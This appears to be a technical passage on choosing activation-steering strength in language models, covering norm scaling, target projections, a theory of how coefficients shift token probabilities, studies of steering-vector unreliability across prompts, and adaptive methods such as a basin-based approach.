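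*Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) compares a target projection with a constant addition in a text-to-speech model that conditions each new piece of speech on the earlier ones. Constant additions can therefore compound, since each steered piece shifts the starting point for the next. A target projection limits this because its correction shrinks to zero as the activation reaches the target. This favors a target over a fixed coefficient for long outputs, but an addition scaled to the norm could also compound, and the comparison doesn't include one.

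A fair test between models would reuse the rule for finding the target projection, such as the average projection on texts with the concept, rather than the target itself. A projection of 40 could be large in one model and small in another because their activation norms differ. The experimenter would choose the rule and a fraction of the norm in one model, use unsteered text to calculate the matching target and coefficient in a second model, and then steer the second model without further tuning. Measuring both the intended behavior and the damage from steering would show which setting had carried over.

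## Whether settings carry over between prompts

Even with the model, layer and steering vector fixed, the same setting can have little effect on the answer to one prompt and ruin the answer to another. Scaling by the norm corrects only for differences in activation norm. Prompts also differ in how far their activations already point toward the target concept and in how close the model is to choosing a different next token.

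### Three differences between prompts

Per-token scaling removes the differences in norm but not those in the starting projection. Take two activations with the same norm, one with a cosine of −0.3 with the steering vector and the other with a cosine of 0.3. By the earlier cosine formula, an addition with $\eta = 0.5$ changes these to

$$\frac{-0.3 + 0.5}{\sqrt{1 - 0.3 + 0.25}} \approx 0.21 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.3 + 0.5}{\sqrt{1 + 0.3 + 0.25}} \approx 0.64$$

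The two activations have equal norms, so per-token scaling adds the same amount to both, and one ends up with a cosine with the steering vector three times as large as the other's. Setting a target projection corrects this. If both norms are 100, the projections start at −30 and 30. A target of 40 adds 70 units to the first activation and 10 to the second, and both end with a cosine of 0.39.

In the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, norms typically vary by only 10–15% across tokens. Suppose a constant addition has $\eta = 0.5$ for a token of average norm. If two tokens start at right angles to the steering vector, one 10% longer than average and one 10% shorter, their cosines with the vector end at 0.41 and 0.49. If two tokens instead have average norm and starting cosines of −0.05 and 0.05, they end at 0.41 and 0.48. A small difference in starting angle therefore matters about as much as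 the usual spread in norms, so norm scaling can remove only part of the variation between prompts. Norm scaling should help more in Gemma 2, whose norms vary more.

A target projection corrects for an activation's starting projection but not its norm, so reaching a projection of 40 turns a short activation further toward the concept than a long one. A target cosine corrects for both.

Neither scheme corrects for how close another token is to becoming the most likely one. A language model gives each possible next token a logit, a score that is higher for more probable tokens. Suppose the logit of "happy" is 0.2 below the leading word's on one prompt and 5 below on another, and steering raises it by 1 relative to the leading word's on both. The most likely word changes on the first prompt but not on the second. This can happen even if the two activations have the same norm and the same projection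 onto $\hat v$, because the logits also depend on every other direction in $h$.

### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how next-token probabilities depend on the steering coefficient in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its vocabulary is divided into groups of tokens, one for each concept, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one group. A token has one probability after all contexts from its own group and a lower one after all others.

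The model has no layers and no normalization. It stores a freely learned vector for each context, and a single matrix turns that vector into logits. The theory also assumes that training reproduced the probabilities in the data perfectly.

In this model, adding $\alpha v$ multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

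$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $c$ is the context, and $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of $z$ after the contexts with the concept minus its average after the contexts without it. $M(z)$ is positive for tokens that belong to the concept and zero or negative for all others.

The slope of each token's probability is

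$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z \mid c)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z \mid c)\,\big(M(z) - \bar M(\alpha)\big)$$

where $\bar M(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. Stronger steering moves probability toward tokens with a high $M$, so this average keeps rising. A token becomes more likely while its own $M$ is above the average, peaks when the average catches up, and then becomes less likely. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ rise at every coefficient, and only those with the lowest fall throughout. Tokens outside the concept peak at lower coefficients than tokens that belong to it.

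The peak depends on the context because the unsteered probabilities affect the average. Suppose the only candidates are "delighted", "happy" and "fine", and a joy vector gives them $M$ values of 2, 1 and 0. Without steering, their probabilities are 5%, 15% and 80% on prompt A, and 10%, 50% and 40% on prompt B. The formula gives these results:

| Coefficient | "Happy" on A | "Delighted" on A | "Happy" on B | "Delighted" on B |
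|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.69 | 23% | 15% | 56% | 22% |
| 1.39 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 40% |
| 2.08 | 23% | 62% | 37% | 59% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at a coefficient of 1.39 on prompt A and 0.69 on prompt B. By 1.39, it has fallen back to its unsteered value on prompt B. Adding the steering vector changes the logits identically on both prompts, so the difference in peaks comes entirely from the unsteered probabilities, and normalizing the coefficient couldn't remove it.

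The total probability of the target concept never falls as the coefficient grows. It follows an S-shaped curve, even while the probabilities of individual concept words peak and then decline.

At very large coefficients, the simplified model puts all its probability on the tokens with the highest $M$, while a transformer's output approaches the fixed distribution described earlier, which is the same for every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the coefficient at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it.

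### How well the theory fits real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil and medicine. As they steered middle layers more strongly, most of the concept words they tracked became more likely and then less likely, while a few kept becoming more likely. At early layers, the words that became more likely and then less likely were less often related to the concept.

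The S-shaped curve was less reliable. Another language model judged how often a concept appeared in 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every coefficient. The expected curve appeared more often than not, but results were less consistent for Llama 2 and for difficult concepts such as lying. Some of the mismatch came from the judging model, which had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evidence of evil. Stricter instructions removed much of a false early rise in the curve.

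The general shape of the curves seems to carry over to real models better than the formula does. The tokens that dominated at large coefficients generally had the most extreme $M$ values only at the final layer. We would expect the formula to work best there, since no later blocks can respond to the addition.

The theory's assumptions exclude prompts that mix several concepts, and concepts such as honesty that don't match a fixed list of words. The theory shows that the best coefficient can vary between prompts, but it doesn't predict how much it varies in a real model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave it to future work to find a rule for adapting the coefficient to the prompt.

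### Steering can push some answers the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on individual two-choice questions from 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality and values. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat with raw difference-of-means vectors at the last prompt token, using seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they subtracted the unwanted answer's logit from the intended answer's logit at every coefficient, then fitted a straight line through the seven differences. A slope of 2 means that raising the coefficient by 1 increases the difference by 2.

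The slopes varied widely within each dataset. In many of the least steerable datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning the vector made the intended answer to those questions less likely.

None of the three differences between prompts explains these reversals well. The slope measures how far the logits move, whether or not the model's choice changes. Norms probably contribute little, since they vary little at the last prompt token in the newer Llama and Qwen models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured. A different positive coefficient would make a negative effect larger or smaller but wouldn't normally reverse it. The direction itself is more likely the problem, because it may not represent the intended behavior on every question.

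Tan and colleagues found that the answer format was one cause of the variation between questions. They had balanced the training examples so that the intended answer was A as often as B. But the vector for one type of corrigibility still worked better when the intended answer was B, and a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. The answer's letter and whether it meant "yes" or "no" explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

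Vectors built from plain prompts were also tested on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Datasets that had responded well to steering usually still did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the average effect was weaker, particularly for Qwen.

Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The rank correlation between the difference in behavior and transfer success was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model toward something it wouldn't otherwise do.

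Changing the prompts used to build the vector doesn't seem to solve the problem. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of training prompt and found that none was clearly the best. All seven produced the intended effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between test questions and often went in the wrong direction.

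Steering worked better when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and also when activations with and without the behavior were well separated. Braun's (2026) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, covers 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and reports the same two predictors. It concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent the behavior.

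The length of a raw vector can give some warning of this. Suppose two training pairs have the differences $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. Each has length 3.2, but their average is $(1, 0)$, with length 1, because their second components cancel. Each difference has a cosine of 0.32 with the average. When all the differences have the same length, their average cosine with $v$ is the length of $v$ divided by that shared length. This is another reason to record the raw length before rescaling the vector.

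### Steering only the tokens that need it

The best coefficient can also depend on what the prompt asks for. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the tone of summaries written by Gemma 3 12B. With a neutral prompt, the average sentiment score reached about 0.5 or −0.5 only with a coefficient of about 1.5 in either direction. When the prompt also asked for the target tone, a coefficient of 0.5 was enough. Part of the change came from the prompt itself, but a coefficient chosen on neutral prompts could be too strong for a user who has already asked for the behavior.

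They also tested a simple way to adjust for this on Gemma 3 4B. At each step, their method measures the activation's position on a line where 0 is the average example without the behavior and 1 is the average example with it. The method adds the full steering vector unless the activation is beyond 1, in which case it adds nothing.

Compared with steering every token at a coefficient of 1, this method damaged the text less but also weakened the intended effect, especially on readability. The effect on sentiment weakened less, and on a dataset of chat conversations its average didn't fall. The method needs only one projection per token, so it adds very little computation. However, the comparison doesn't show whether a smaller constant coefficient would give the same balance between control and text quality.

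*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes several other ways to adapt the strength. CAST steers an input only if its activations are similar enough to a reference direction. Another method uses a trained network to choose one strength for the whole input. MERA changes activations more the further they are from a classifier's boundary between the original and desired behavior. CAST and MERA, like the target projections that Stolfo and colleagues used, adjust to where an activation is before steering, but they don't measure how close the next token is to changing.

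### Testing how later layers respond

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) choose the steering strength by testing how later layers respond to each activation. They rotate the activation step by step toward the steering vector, pass each rotated version through several layers, and measure how quickly the output changes with the angle.

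Within some ranges of angles, rotating an activation hardly changes the output. Finlayson and colleagues call these ranges basins, because the layers draw nearby activations in them closer together. Between two basins, a small rotation changes the output much more. When they rotated activations from English text toward Chinese in a Llama model, the model produced English tokens in one basin and Chinese tokens in the next.

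The method steers each activation to the point in the next basin where the output changes most slowly. If the only other basin is in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese, the method doesn't steer. In the rare cases where it finds no other basin, it uses a fixed coefficient tuned in advance.

The method was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either language. The last row uses the best strength for each token, chosen by checking the results.

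| Choice of strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, web | Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector, coefficient of 1 | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| One tuned coefficient | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Basin method | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

On Wikipedia, tuning a single coefficient reduced the share of non-Chinese tokens by 6 percentage points. The basin method reduced it by another 0.6 points, about a tenth of what the best strength for each token would have achieved. It did better on the other web pages, where it achieved 1.6 points of a possible 4.3-point reduction. The fixed coefficient had been tuned on Wikipedia, so choosing the strength for each token may be more useful when the prompts differ from those used for tuning.

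This improvement requires much more computation than a projection, because the model has to process many trial versions of each activation. The test also covers only one pair of languages and checks only the next token, so it doesn't show whether longer answers would remain coherent.

Even with the best strength for each token, about 4% of the outputs were not in Chinese. In most of these cases, the model was completing a partly written word, which it did in English at every strength.
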